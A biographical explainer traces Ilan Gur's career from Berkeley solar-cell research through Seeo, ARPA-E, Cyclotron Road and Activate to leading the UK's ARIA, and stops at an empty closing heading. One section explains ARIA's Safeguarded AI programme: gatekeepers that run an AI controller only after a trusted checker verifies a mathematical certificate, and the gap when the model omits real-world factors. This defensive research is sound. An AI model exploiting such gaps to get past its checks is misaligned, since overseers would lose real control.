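# Ilan Gur: career from Berkeley materials science to ARIA and after

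## What did Gur do as a scientist, battery entrepreneur and ARPA-E official?

Ilan Gur is an American materials scientist and entrepreneur, best known as the first chief executive of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public body that funds high-risk research. He earned bachelor's, master's and doctoral degrees in materials science and engineering at the University of California, Berkeley, and was in the fourth year of his doctorate in 2005. In 2007 he joined the founding team of the battery company Seeo. From 2011 to 2014 he worked at the Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), the US Department of Energy agency that funds early energy technology. In 2014 he founded Cyclotron Road, a fellowship programme for scientists who want to turn research into products, and he later ran its successor, Activate. The UK government appointed him to ARIA in July 2022. He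 left in early 2026 and in April became a senior fellow at the American organisation Renaissance Philanthropy.

Gur's start-ups came before ARPA-E, although some short biographies put them after it. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, carried a biography from his time at the agency, *Ilan Gur*, which lists Seeo as a past job.

### Solar cells from a solution

When Gur began research, many scientists doubted that silicon would ever make solar power cheap. Making even a simple silicon cell requires a high vacuum and temperatures between 400 and 1,400 °C, according to Berkeley Lab's *Sunny Future for Nanocrystal Solar Cells* (2005). Plastic cells cost far less, but they convert light poorly and degrade in air. Gur joined chemist Paul Alivisatos's group, which worked on a third material, semiconductor crystals a few nanometres (billionths of a metre) across that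 chemists can suspend in a liquid and spread like ink. Gur told Jacobs in *Episode 60* of the podcast My Climate Journey that the group wanted to print solar cells like newspaper.

*Air-Stable All-Inorganic Nanocrystal Solar Cells Processed from Solution* (2005), which Gur wrote with Neil Fromer, Michael Geier and Alivisatos, presented a cell whose light-absorbing part consisted entirely of inorganic nanocrystals. The team spread a solution of cadmium telluride rods over a spinning plate of coated glass, which left a film about 100 nanometres thick. They added a film of cadmium selenide on top in the same way, then a metal contact.

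Light that enters either film frees an electron and leaves a positive gap, or hole. The cell produces current only if the two separate before they recombine. In a silicon cell, manufacturers add impurities that give one side spare electrons and the other spare holes, and the resulting electric field pulls the charges apart. The nanocrystal films held almost no free charge in the dark, so such a field was very unlikely. The team attributed the separation to a step in energy at the boundary between the films. An electron has less energy in the selenide and a hole has less energy in the telluride, so the two end up on opposite sides and drift to opposite contacts.

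Current passed through the two-layer cell mainly in one direction, as it should in a solar cell. To test whether the metal contacts caused this, the team built cells of similar thickness from only one of the materials. Current passed through these about equally well in both directions, so the contacts could not be the cause. A single film that blended both crystals gave almost no voltage.

A cell's efficiency is the power it delivers divided by the power of the light falling on it:

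efficiency = (current density × voltage × fill factor) ÷ light power

The current is measured with the cell short-circuited and the voltage with it disconnected. The fill factor corrects for the fact that no cell delivers both at once. Standard test light carries 100 milliwatts per square centimetre. The first cells gave 0.58 milliamps per square centimetre, 0.41 volts and a fill factor of 0.40, for an efficiency of about 0.1%. The team then treated the films with cadmium chloride and baked them at 400 °C for 15 minutes to fuse the crystals. The current rose twentyfold, the voltage hardly changed, and efficiency reached 2.1%. A different metal contact brought the best cell to 2.9%, which was level with the best plastic cells of the time and well below silicon. Baking also removed part of the manufacturing advantage, since 400 °C is the bottom of the range that Berkeley Lab quoted for conventional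 cells.

The paper also claimed that the cells were durable. A baked cell became 13.6% more efficient after being left in open air. The printed article gave the exposure as 13,000 hours, or about a year and a half, but a correction in December 2005 changed this to roughly 13,000 minutes, or nine days. That is long enough to distinguish the cell from plastic ones that spoil on contact with air, but too short to show whether it would last for decades on a roof.

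About 18 months into his doctorate, Gur built a cost model with help from people at Berkeley's business school. His group had assumed that very cheap cells need not last, because the owner could print new ones. But much of the cost of solar electricity comes from mounting, wiring, installation and upkeep, and a short-lived cell spreads that cost over far fewer years. Gur concluded that a cell lasting five years could not compete on cost with a silicon cell lasting thirty, even if the five-year cell were free.

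On another podcast, Idea Machines (2020), he said that the group then stopped using organic ingredients in its cells. In his interviews, he says a paper in *Science* came before this change, which does not quite fit the dates, because the all-inorganic cell appeared in 2005, when he was a fourth-year student. More probably, the earlier paper was the group's 2002 work on cells that mixed plastic with nanocrystals, and the 2005 cell resulted from the change.

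### The second start-up

Later biographies, such as the Federation of American Scientists' *Ilan Gur*, credit him with founding two science-based start-ups but name only Seeo. The other was Solexant, which, according to ITIF, was based on Gur's doctoral results and patents. Damoder Reddy and Alivisatos founded the company in 2006, according to Greentech Media's *Thin-Film Solar Startup Solexant Re-Emerges From Stealth*. Berkeley Lab licensed its nanocrystal solar patents exclusively to Solexant in 2008.

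Gur told Idea Machines that he helped establish Solexant and expected to become its chief technology officer but never went to work there, so "founded" overstates his role. Solexant planned to coat rolls of flexible metal foil with cadmium telluride ink. It raised $41.5 million in June 2010 (pv magazine, *Solexant's nanocrystal solar technology receives USD$41.5 million*, 2010) and more than $60 million in all. After about two years of silence, it reappeared, having replaced cadmium telluride, the compound Gur had worked on, with another semiconductor, copper indium gallium selenide.

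### Seeo and the solid electrolyte

In a lithium-ion battery, lithium ions travel between two electrodes during charging and use. They move through an electrolyte, which is usually a salt in a flammable organic liquid. Lithium can build up unevenly on the negative electrode and grow into thin metal spikes called dendrites. If a dendrite reaches the other electrode, it causes a short circuit, which heats the cell and may ignite the liquid. A negative electrode made of pure lithium metal makes this problem worse, but it is also the most attractive option because it needs no host material to hold the lithium, which would add weight and bulk without storing any energy.

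A stiff solid would resist the spikes and not catch fire. But ions move through a polymer largely as its chains shift, so softer polymers usually conduct better. Block copolymers can avoid this trade-off. Each molecule is a chain of two or more different polymers bonded end to end. The polymers do not mix, but the bonds stop them from drifting far apart, so the material settles into separate regions nanometres wide. Soft regions carry the ions, while rigid regions keep the material's shape. Nitash Balsara, the Berkeley professor behind the work, told Berkeley Lab that people had generally expected a more fluid electrolyte to conduct faster, but that the research showed this was not generally true.

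A Seeo patent, *Solid electrolyte material manufacturable by polymer processing methods*, describes an example electrolyte with an elastic modulus (a measure of stiffness) above one million pascals, about that of soft rubber, and an ionic conductivity of at least 0.00001 siemens per centimetre. Both figures are for 90 °C, so they don't show how such a battery would perform in a cold car.

Before Seeo started in 2007, Balsara and his first Berkeley graduate student, Hany Eitouni, tried to make an artificial muscle from a polymer that responds to electricity. The muscle was disappointing, but the chemistry led to the electrolyte, and Mohit Singh's postdoctoral research laid the foundation for what Seeo used. According to Berkeley Lab, Seeo raised $44 million in six rounds of venture funding, won two Department of Energy awards of $6.2 million and $4.9 million, and built a pilot production line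 in Hayward, California. The German manufacturer Bosch bought the company in 2015 for an undisclosed price; Fortune's *Seeo* dates the news to 27 August.

Sources differ on whether Gur was a founder of the company. Berkeley Lab's history credits Balsara, Eitouni and Singh but not Gur, while ITIF calls him "Co-Founder and Director". Gur was more exact when he told Idea Machines that he was a member of the founding team and "employee number one", with no background in batteries. Vinod Khosla's new venture firm invested the first roughly $2 million, although a battery expert it consulted had given ten reasons why the idea would fail. Gur bought a phone, looked for laboratory space and haggled over delivery of a glovebox, a sealed chamber for handling materials that react with air.

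There is also evidence that Gur did technical work. Gur is one of four inventors on the patent described above (Singh, Gur and colleagues, 2012), which they filed in November 2008, and Berkeley Lab lists Gur as one of five principal investigators for the electrolyte. It is therefore fair to call Gur a "co-founder", in the usual start-up sense of someone who helped build the company from its first days, but "founder" alone wrongly suggests that the idea or the science was Gur's.

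Much of Gur's job was to find out whether the material was worth anything to battery makers, and many of the early assumptions proved wrong. The team had estimated a fivefold improvement, but once Gur understood how manufacturers build batteries, the figure was closer to 1.2 times. The design also needed lithium foil a few microns (thousandths of a millimetre) thick. Foil of 100 microns was cheap and easy to handle, but only one supplier sold 10-micron foil, at 1,000 to 10,000 times the price. The team then had to consider developing its own way of making thin lithium, which no one had budgeted for.

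Gur left Seeo in about its fourth year, four or five years before its sale to Bosch. He told Jacobs that he no longer expected the company to earn its investors the return they wanted in the time they wanted, and he credited the sale largely to the co-founders who stayed. Eitouni's explanation of the sale is consistent with Gur's doubts. He said that after the troubles of other American battery firms, only a larger company had the money to bring the technology to market. Bosch acquired a promising material in pilot production, with experimental cells that Eitouni said stored twice the usual energy.

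### ARPA-E and the ARPA model

Congress created ARPA-E in 2007 and gave it its first $400 million in 2009, according to ARPA-E (2016). The agency was modelled on DARPA, the US defence research agency. In the ARPA model, experts on fixed terms each design a programme, choose its projects and can stop them. The National Academies noted that ARPA-E is structured differently from most federal research funders in several ways.

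A programme director comes from a university or a company for about three years to design and run one programme. The director first surveys a field for an important, neglected problem, then sets a technical goal and invites proposals from universities, companies and national laboratories. Each funded project has milestones. Staff visit the teams, read quarterly reports and end projects that miss their goals. Gur said the short term frees directors from pursuing promotion, since nobody stays long enough to need one.

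Gur joined ARPA-E in 2011 as senior adviser for commercialisation. He set up a technology-to-market team with a colleague, Sanjay Wagle, and later with Cheryl Martin, who came in to lead it. The team was meant to keep researchers in touch with likely buyers and aware of costs, which the Berkeley solar group had not been. Its work continued after he left. In a recruiting presentation, Kizilyalli (2022), then an associate director at ARPA-E, listed business development and cost analysis among a technology-to-market adviser's duties, and gave the agency's test of a project as "If it works… will it matter?"

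As a programme director, Gur ran AMPED (Advanced Management and Protection of Energy Storage Devices), which ARPA-E announced in August 2012. While most battery research at the time sought new chemistries, AMPED funded better sensing and control of existing batteries. Without data on conditions inside a cell, a control system has to keep well within safe limits, which leaves some of the battery's capacity unused. GE's research arm, for instance, received $3.1 million for thin sensors that would map temperature and pressure across every cell in a pack. Gur told Jacobs that better management could do as much for batteries as 50 to 70 years of work on chemistry.

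AMPED had a budget of $30.1 million, and its awards ranged from $0.6 million to $4.0 million. ARPA-E's *Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2013), the agency's annual report to Congress, gives the number of projects as 12, 13 and 14 on different pages, but its full list has 14, and CleanTechnica's *NREL, DOE’s ARPA-E, & Others Team Up To Improve EV Battery Management* (2013) also gives 14. Gur also managed projects outside AMPED. The transcript of an interview with Powers, host of the podcast Experts Only, gives his portfolio as "50 billion", presumably a slip for 50 million, since ARPA-E had awarded only about $770 million since its creation.

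Results are easier to find for ARPA-E as a whole than for Gur's part of it. By early 2013, 17 projects had received about $70 million from ARPA-E and then attracted more than $450 million of private money, but AMPED had barely begun. ITIF (2017) found that companies with ARPA-E funding raised more private capital than other clean-energy start-ups. Some of that gap may exist because the agency picked strong companies that might have raised the money anyway. The Association of American Universities, whose members are research universities, counts $15.2 billion of private follow-on investment against $4.21 billion of ARPA-E funding in AAU (2026). These totals don't show whether AMPED's $30 million was well spent, or what the technology-to-market team added.

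Gur was dissatisfied with the kinds of teams ARPA-E could fund. University teams had good ideas but often moved on before anyone had made them useful. Start-ups had the right focus, but there were fewer to fund each year because venture investors had lost interest in such early-stage research. As his term ran out, he and several colleagues began planning an alternative for scientists caught between universities and start-ups, and the plan became Cyclotron Road.

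## How did Cyclotron Road and Activate help scientists start companies?

Gur based Cyclotron Road at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab), one of the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories. The programme is an entrepreneurial fellowship that supports scientists for a fixed period while they turn research into a product or company. Activate, a non-profit that began as the programme's partner, now offers the same kind of fellowship across the United States.

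### The gap between research and investment

Gur illustrated the problem in *The Innovator Gap* (MIT Technology Review, 2017) with an applicant he called Tom. Tom had trained for a decade in materials science and had a new way to make semiconductors for lighting, electric cars and other uses. Early results were good, but the idea was too speculative for private investors and too applied for academic laboratories, which in Gur's view focus narrowly on new discoveries. Cyclotron Road had more qualified applicants than places and turned Tom down. He spent some of his savings on the idea, then gave up and asked Gur to introduce him to someone at a hedge fund.

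Physics Today's *The road from academia to entrepreneurship* describes the same gap using technology readiness levels, which rate a technology's maturity from 1 to 9. Universities typically work at levels 1 to 3 with grants from governments and foundations, while corporations often fund levels 7 to 9. Tom needed electron microscopes and possibly years to get through levels 4 to 6, which a software founder can do in months with a laptop.

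Venture investors had turned away from hard energy technology once they learned how much time and money each round of trial and error takes. Gur and his colleague Sebastien Lounis wrote in *A Leaner Launchpad for Hard Energy Technology*, published by Greentech Media, that more research money might not be enough to fix this, because many of the scientists who could use it were leaving for other careers.

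Gur had also learned at Seeo that venture money limits what a company can do. He told Idea Machines that a large company showed early interest in buying the battery start-up for perhaps $30 million, when $5 million had been invested in it. The buyer could have manufactured the technology, which Seeo could not yet do. The board opposed a sale because a gain that size makes little difference to a large venture fund.

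Gur's favourite counterexample was SunPower, whose founder left a Stanford professorship in the 1970s and spent 15 to 20 years developing solar cells before Japan and Germany began to subsidise them. Gur thought no early investor could make a good return after such a long wait, and he wanted governments to fund start-ups like this as applied research laboratories. He understood why officials hesitate, since start-ups have fewer controls on spending than universities. Nobody loses a job for funding a Stanford professor, but funding the next Theranos, the fraudulent blood-testing company, would be "death", he said in extracts published in Acquisition Talk's *The challenges of funding deep tech, moving from science to products* (2021).

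### How the fellowship works

Gur first thought of the problem as one of institutions, until a colleague at ARPA-E told him it was about people. He then talked to Horst Simon, Berkeley Lab's deputy director, who had been considering a scheme to form companies around the laboratory's own research. They decided instead to bring in outsiders with their own ideas and let them use the laboratory. Berkeley Lab paid for a pilot. There was money for four places, and Gur told Jacobs that 150 people with PhDs had applied within two and a half weeks of the website going up in 2014.

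Applicants need to be scientists or engineers who have worked closely on the technology and will lead its development. Gur reasoned that the technology, the application and the market would all probably change, so the person was the only fixed asset at the start. He thought many people could run a shop, but very few both understand a new material well enough to change direction when an experiment fails and want to look for customers. The selectors therefore picked the strongest people first, then asked whether two years of support would make a difference to their projects. They rejected one plan for a worldwide network of hydrogen stations because it depended mostly on policy and finance.

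Activate's *2025 Annual Impact Report* cites over 800 applications a year and an acceptance rate below 6%. More than ten specialists review each application that reaches the final week.

The fellowship lasts two years. At Berkeley Lab, each fellow now receives $115,000 a year to live on, health insurance, and allowances for relocation and travel, according to Cyclotron Road's *Empowering Tomorrow's Technology Leaders*. Each project gets $100,000 to $150,000 of research support at the laboratory. One fellow with one project therefore costs at least $330,000 over the two years, before staff and overheads. Fellows can use the laboratory's equipment, including a supercomputer and a centre for nanoscale materials, and work with its scientists. They also attend weekly classes on starting a business.

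Fellows own their inventions outright or jointly. Gur said this was one reason to make them fellows rather than employees, who usually have to assign their inventions to their employer. Activate takes no shares in the companies. Gur estimated that to pay for itself from shares, the programme would have to take 30 to 50% of each company at entry, which no sensible founder would accept. Taking shares would also tempt the selectors to choose people who were already close to success.

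Governments and donors provide most of the funding. The Department of Energy's advanced manufacturing office was one of the first funders after the pilot, and DARPA, philanthropies and the state of California have also contributed. Companies provide smaller sponsorships, which Gur valued mainly because they gave fellows access to people who knew what industry needed. In 2025 Activate had revenue of $30.7 million, 56% of it from government contracts and 42% from foundations and individuals.

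Gur acknowledged problems that the fellowship didn't solve. Fellows found it hard to recruit experienced entrepreneurs, many of whom had tried to build energy companies in the 2000s and did not want to try again. A device that works in the laboratory also has to work at the scale of a power plant before industry will trust it, and few investors pay for that step.

### Fervo Energy, from entry to flotation

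The programme's largest financial success is Fervo Energy, a geothermal company. Traditional geothermal plants need a natural underground reservoir. Tim Latimer, an engineer in the oil and gas industry, thought horizontal drilling could remove this need. Fervo drills sideways through hot rock and fractures it to create a reservoir. Latimer met his co-founder, the geothermal scientist Jack Norbeck, at Stanford, and both became fellows in 2018.

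Activate at first failed to win government grants for the pair, so it funded them with philanthropic money, according to Activate's *Enter* (2026). At the laboratory, Norbeck worked on proppant, the material that holds fractures open so that fluid can pass through. Nobody knew much about how it behaves at the temperatures Fervo would encounter, so he and Berkeley Lab scientists ran an experiment to find out.

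Fervo raised a small first round at the start of the fellowship and $11 million about a year later. In 2023 it launched a pilot plant in Nevada with Google, and in 2024 it signed a 15-year contract with the utility Southern California Edison. On 13 May 2026 it listed on Nasdaq, selling 70 million shares at $27 each for $1.89 billion. At that price the company was worth more than $7.7 billion, according to Latitude Media's *How Fervo plans to spend its $1.9 billion IPO*. Fortune (2026) reported a value above $10 billion once trading began.

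These valuations rest largely on expected growth. When Fervo listed, it had a working pilot but no operating commercial power station, and it expected its first, in Utah, to deliver power by the end of 2026 (Energy Connects' *Geothermal Firm Fervo Soars 35% After $1.89 Billion IPO*).

It is also hard to say how much of this Fervo owes to the fellowship. Norbeck had almost no business experience when he arrived, and he said the laboratory sped up the technology's development in a way that would not have been possible elsewhere. But Latimer had already written about a new energy revolution in his business school application, about four years before he became a fellow. Other programmes, including Breakthrough Energy, also gave Fervo early support.

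### From Cyclotron Road to Activate

Berkeley Lab set up Cyclotron Road early on as a partnership with a little-known non-profit. Around 2019, the non-profit won foundation money to expand nationally and launched publicly as Activate, with Gur as chief executive. Its first new site was in Boston, in collaboration with MIT and its Lincoln Laboratory.

Cyclotron Road remains a Berkeley Lab programme. The laboratory provides the space, equipment and scientific help, while Activate trains the fellows and has run the application system. Activate includes Cyclotron Road's fellows in its own totals.

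The Department of Energy separately copied the model. It launched the Lab-Embedded Entrepreneurship Program (LEEP) in 2015 with Cyclotron Road as the first site, and by 2017 the Argonne and Oak Ridge national laboratories had their own versions, as ITIF's *Expand DOE's LEEP Program* (2017) noted. In July 2026 the department chose 29 people from 27 start-ups for places at four laboratories.

Activate grew from nine fellows in 2015 to 142 by the end of 2022, the year Gur left for ARIA, with 106 companies in four communities. In *Activate CEO Ilan Gur to Become CEO of Top UK Innovation Agency*, its chair, Schindler, said nearly $1 billion had been raised and named an interim successor to Gur from 15 August. Much of the growth came later. Activate opened a community in Houston in 2023 and began a programme in Singapore in 2025. The pilot required everyone to move to Berkeley, but fellows in a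 group called Activate Anywhere stay where they are and meet in person every quarter.

### Results

The latest totals come from the organisations that run or fund the fellowships. Berkeley Lab's *Cyclotron Road Welcomes 11 New Entrepreneurial Fellows* (2026) gives the figures for Cyclotron Road, and Activate publishes its own. For LEEP, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Aligns Lab-Embedded Entrepreneurship Program Under OTC* gives the company and funding totals, and Teknovation.biz gives the number of founders and the success rate. The rows overlap, so they cannot be added together.

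| Programme | Fellows | Companies | Money raised | Companies still active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclotron Road (July 2026) | 131 | 100 | over $4.9 billion | no figure |
| Activate (autumn 2026) | 353 | 236 (July 2025) | $6.5 billion | 97% (July 2025) |
| LEEP, all laboratories (2026) | 239 | 202 | over $6 billion | 92% "success rate" |

On these figures, only about seven of Activate's 236 companies had closed by July 2025. But most of the companies were young. About 94 had joined in 2024 or 2025, so 40% were still in the two-year fellowship, which paid their founders' living costs. The official who runs LEEP compared its 92% with start-ups in general, about half of which fail within five years. But LEEP companies had to pass a selection panel, and many are less than five years old.

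Survival figures also give little information about fellows who dropped their projects. Gur mentioned one who became a professor at Oxford and a couple of others who went to work at Apple. He did not regard these as failures, since part of the fellowship's purpose was to find out whether an idea deserved a company.

The money raised is unevenly spread among the companies. When Berkeley Lab marked the programme's tenth anniversary, Fervo had raised over $700 million, about a sixth of the $4.3 billion total, even before its flotation. Investment also reflects what investors expect. Activate's companies had raised $5 billion by the end of 2025, but Activate put their earned revenue at $160 million.

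The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, reviewed the wider LEEP programme in April 2024. The Department of Energy's reply, *OTT Response to SEAB and Recommended Action* (Chan, 2025), says that the board judged the programme a success but found that costs and procedures varied between laboratories and that the legal agreements caused difficulties. The reply also claims more than $42 of economic impact for every dollar the department spent, but it doesn't explain the calculation or compare the fellows with similar scientists who had no fellowship.

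Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of the success the fellowship caused. As with ARPA-E's companies, those selected might have done well anyway, and Activate accepts fewer than 6% of applicants. If fellows do better than the applicants who were turned away, the gap has two parts:

gap in results = effect of the fellowship + gap that would have existed without it

Suppose 70 of 100 fellows raise money and 30 of 100 rejected applicants do. If 60 of the fellows would have raised money without the fellowship, it accounts for 10 points of the 40-point gap, and selection accounts for the other 30.

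Activate (2023) claimed more than this evidence supports when it wrote that its fellows' companies "simply wouldn't exist" without it. Some founders do say so. Etosha Cave, who joined the first cohort with a plan to turn carbon dioxide into chemicals, said her company, Twelve, would not exist without Cyclotron Road. Gur recalled others from that cohort who expected to go into academia or management consulting instead. Founders know their own plans best, so this testimony is some evidence for the claim, and Tom's move into finance is consistent with it. But it comes from a few people, mostly successful ones, and none of them can know what another backer might have offered a year later.

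A better test would compare the last fellows chosen with the applicants who narrowly missed out. Gur told Jacobs that about 50 strong candidates might want support in a given year, and that the team did not know how many it could afford until the day it made the offers. Some good applicants therefore missed out because of that year's budget, and their later careers would show roughly what happens to similar people without a fellowship. Neither Activate nor the department appears to have published such a study. It would have to account for repeat applicants, who submitted more than a quarter of Activate's applications in 2025.

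## How did Gur set up and run ARIA?

ARIA began as a British attempt to reproduce DARPA. Dominic Cummings, chief adviser to then prime minister Boris Johnson, wanted an agency that could back risky research without the procedures that bind other public funders. Parliament passed the Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act in 2022, and the agency formally started in January 2023 with initial funding of about £800 million.

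On 3 September 2025, Gur and ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, gave evidence to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, published as *Work of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency* (2025). Emily Darlington, an MP who helped set up an earlier UK funder, the Technology Strategy Board, said that its founders had also looked at DARPA and tried to build risk-taking into it. In her view, its appetite for risk faded as it turned into today's Innovate UK. Clifford, a former Innovate UK board member, replied that Innovate UK has no separate mandate to take risks, while ARIA has one in law.

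The Act does not limit ARIA to one field, and it allows for much of the research to fail. It also exempts ARIA from freedom of information requests, which let anyone ask a public body for its records. ARIA also has unusual financial freedom because the government approved a single business case at the start, so it draws its money in instalments without asking the Treasury to approve each programme.

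### Appointment and pay

In February 2022, the government named Peter Highnam, deputy director of DARPA, as ARIA's first chief executive, but he never started, according to eeNews Europe's *UK tech agency ARIA in disarray after failed CEO appointment*. In July, the Business Secretary, Kwasi Kwarteng, appointed Gur and Clifford together. The UK government's *Innovation heavyweights appointed to lead new Advanced Research and Invention Agency* describes Clifford as co-founder of Entrepreneur First, which helps people start technology companies. Both took up their posts on 15 August 2022.

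The £455,000 that some profiles give as Gur's salary is roughly his whole pay package. ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024–25* (2025) puts his salary at £380,000 to £385,000. He also received a travel allowance of £5,000 to £10,000, performance pay of £40,000 to £45,000 and pension contributions of £19,000. The report gives a total of £455,000 to £460,000, but the published ranges for salary and allowances, performance pay and pension add up to slightly less than £455,000 even at their highest. The total fits the previous year's figures, so it may be a copying error.

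### From a person to a programme

Gur told the Lords that ARIA backs "people and then projects", much as he had with his fellowships. It recruits programme directors in groups, for terms of three to five years. Gur looked for technical depth, independence and a willingness to change course. The first eight directors produced seven programmes. ARIA lists their backgrounds on its team page.

| Programme director | Background | Subject of first programme |
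|---|---|---|
| Angie Burnett | plant biology | plants with synthetic parts inside their cells |
| Suraj Bramhavar | electrical engineering, start-ups | AI hardware at a thousandth of the cost |
| Jacques Carolan | quantum physics, neuroscience | precise treatment of brain circuits |
| Jenny Read | vision science | robot hardware |
| David "davidad" Dalrymple | software, AI safety | mathematical guarantees for AI |
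| Mark Symes | electrochemistry | ways to cool the climate |
| Sarah Bohndiek and Gemma Bale | medical physics and optics | early warning of climate tipping points |

A director first defines an "opportunity space", a broad, important area that gets too little research and seems ready for a breakthrough. The director then writes a programme thesis, which sets out one specific goal within that space and a way to reach it. ARIA publishes drafts and invites criticism. Burnett, for example, held a workshop in Bristol for about 65 people, mainly plant scientists and synthetic biologists who seldom worked together.

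Gur then decided whether to approve the programme. He described four tests for approval in the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)* (2024). Success had to have a reasonable chance of being transformative, the work had to differ from what others already funded, the goal had to be clear to applicants, and the director had to have dealt with regulation and ethics.

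Once a programme has its budget, the director calls for proposals. Outside reviewers comment on them, but the director does not have to follow their advice. Gur recalled that reviewers had argued for the most distinguished applicant in a field, but the director chose a junior researcher whose idea fitted the thesis better.

As at ARPA-E, directors check on projects every quarter and can end them. Bramhavar's programme aimed for a thousandfold improvement because AI companies had told him a gain that large would make them rethink their supply chains. If a project looked likely to reach only a hundredfold, Gur said, Bramhavar would ask whether that was still enough to change the industry's mind and, if not, would probably stop or redirect the project. Within six months Bramhavar had decided that two of his projects were not what he had expected, and ARIA moved to shut them down.

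Two early closures are limited evidence that ARIA reliably stops weak work. Clifford said in September 2025 that the agency was not yet moving money between programmes on a large scale. ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) lists "portfolio management too passive" among its three main strategic risks and describes new annual reviews to address it.

Allison Gardner, an MP on the Commons committee, doubted that the scheme differed much from the short grants researchers already complain about, because difficult equipment may only begin to work after three years. Gur replied that a second or third programme could follow a promising first one. Clifford said that if nobody else wanted to take over the funding after three to five years, ARIA would have failed. Gardner said she was not reassured.

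### Who decided what

Ministers appointed Gur, Clifford and most of the other non-executive board members. They also set Gur's pay and ARIA's budget. The board agrees the annual plan and how much risk the agency should take, but does not get involved in individual programmes or projects. Programme directors choose the subjects and recommend the projects. Gur led their recruitment and approved every programme and major grant. The ideas for work on AI safety and climate cooling therefore came from Dalrymple and Symes, but Gur could have refused either.

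Some choices about the organisation were more clearly Gur's. About three-quarters of the first directors had mainly academic backgrounds, so he and his colleagues sought people from industry and start-ups for the second group of eight, who joined in April 2025. He also pushed ARIA to keep its distance from policy and regulation, because nobody there had been elected. He later told the Commons committee that he had overdone this. Staff on the brain programme had found that they knew things about new devices that regulators needed.

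### Money and staff

In 2025 the government promised ARIA at least £1 billion over the next spending review period. ARIA's spending has risen much more slowly than its commitments, because it pays programme teams over several years.

| Year to 31 March | Total spending | Spending on research | Research agreements at year end | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | £7.9m | none (projects began in May 2024) | none | 37 |
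| 2025 | £30.7m | £16.5m | £295m | 53 |
| 2026 | £152.3m | £128.5m | £514.1m | 86 |

When the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, asked whether £16.5 million of research spending in two years was too little, Gur said the pace was "exactly as expected". But the annual report he had signed two months earlier records that ARIA started later than planned and that its spending had departed from the original business case. Clifford blamed the late start on long British notice periods. By law ARIA could not begin without a finance chief, and the one it wanted took a long time to leave her previous job.

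### Activation partners

Unlike DARPA, which can often count on the American military as a buyer, ARIA has no such customer and expects new companies to take its inventions to market. In October 2024 it announced nine activation partners, outside organisations that help scientists start companies or research projects. It signed agreements with them worth £61 million, though one partner, Google DeepMind, takes no money.

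Several of ARIA's partners run schemes similar to those Gur had run in California. The investment firm Pillar VC places AI researchers in British laboratories as fellows. Another investor, Fifty Years, trains scientists before they set up a company. By March 2026 it had supported 86 people, who had formed 26 companies and raised more than £7.5 million. The average is about £290,000 per company, so most are still at a very early stage. Another partner, Amodo Design, instead builds equipment for more than 55 ARIA-funded teams. It helped one team get from a concept to a working battery for Arctic instruments in three months.

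The partners must do the work in the UK and may not use ARIA's money as investment capital, though the grants to American organisations later drew criticism.

### Safeguarded AI

Dalrymple came to ARIA from a research fellowship in AI safety at Oxford and had earlier co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin. He wanted to use mathematics to guarantee that AI systems behave reliably, and turned this idea into an opportunity space called Mathematics for Safe AI. He published a programme thesis in early 2024, and work began mid-year. The programme has £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*.

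Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that Dalrymple originally wanted to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees where mistakes are dangerous. He hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks those guarantees.

Suppose an AI system is to control a power grid. People first need a mathematical model of the grid, and then a specification, which states what the controller must not do. One kind of specification limits how much the controller may add to the risk of harm:

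probability of a blackout with the AI controller − probability if it does nothing ≤ agreed limit

An AI system then proposes a controller and a certificate, which is evidence that the controller meets the specification. A small, trusted program checks the certificate, and the controller runs only if the check passes.

A barrier function is one type of certificate. It assigns a number to every state of the grid, zero or less in every starting state and above zero in every dangerous state. If the controller never lets the number rise, the grid can never reach a dangerous state. Finding such a function for a large system can be extremely hard, but checking one is much easier, so an AI can do the search without anyone having to trust the AI.

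The proof applies to the model, so if the model leaves out something important about the real grid, a controller can pass the check and still cause a blackout. Ammann accepts that people will still have to examine the specifications and assumptions carefully, and part of the programme funds tools to help them.

The original plan had three parts: mathematical tools, machine learning to train AI systems to use them, and trials in industry. In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the second part. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose AI had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have the skills he had planned to pay for. Shortly before applications closed, he told Ammann and the chief technology officer, Ant Rowstron, that he would probably select no team. Rowstron asked why they didn't stop at once. Dalrymple agreed, and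 Gur approved the change on a call, saying "Great, let's do it." ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for machine learning to the mathematical tools.

In 2026, ARIA dropped a planned second round of trials in physical industries and turned to cybersecurity, where AI was making attacks easier. Dalrymple became technical adviser that year, and Ammann took over as director. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

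Cancelling a competition just before its deadline is the kind of quick decision that the ARPA model is meant to allow. Faster AI progress was part of the reason for the new direction, but Ammann also wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme has therefore given up much of its original aim of changing how the world deploys powerful AI, and now mainly tries to make important software and infrastructure harder to break.

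### What Gur has said about AI

Gur's remarks to Parliament dealt mostly with practical uses. On 12 November 2024 he told the Lords committee about making AI hardware cheaper and using AI to study the brain and the climate.

On 3 September 2025, he told the Commons committee that AI that controls factories, power grids or robots brings "a different set of challenges and risks". He thought companies would reject safety methods that removed the value of AI, so the methods had to let them do something new. His example was a project between the University of Birmingham and AstraZeneca on AI control of drug manufacturing. AstraZeneca could not yet automate this work because it did not know enough about how the controls would affect the drugs.

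Gur also called society's resilience to AI "hugely important". He said that if everyone had a thousand AI agents acting for them, those agents would need reliable ways to trust one another. He wanted ARIA to use AI in its own work, and described a director who tested an idea on 20 or 30 AI agents playing scientists before she presented it to real ones. When MPs raised copyright, he wondered whether ARIA could help develop a way to track what AI models train on.

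At that hearing, Gur did not discuss whether advanced AI could escape human control or cause a catastrophe. Dalrymple, not Gur, made the case for gatekeepers and, in November 2025, warned that AI would soon enable more people to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks. Gur approved the programme because he thought the work worth funding, but he may not have shared all of Dalrymple's reasons.

### Regional funding and conflicts of interest

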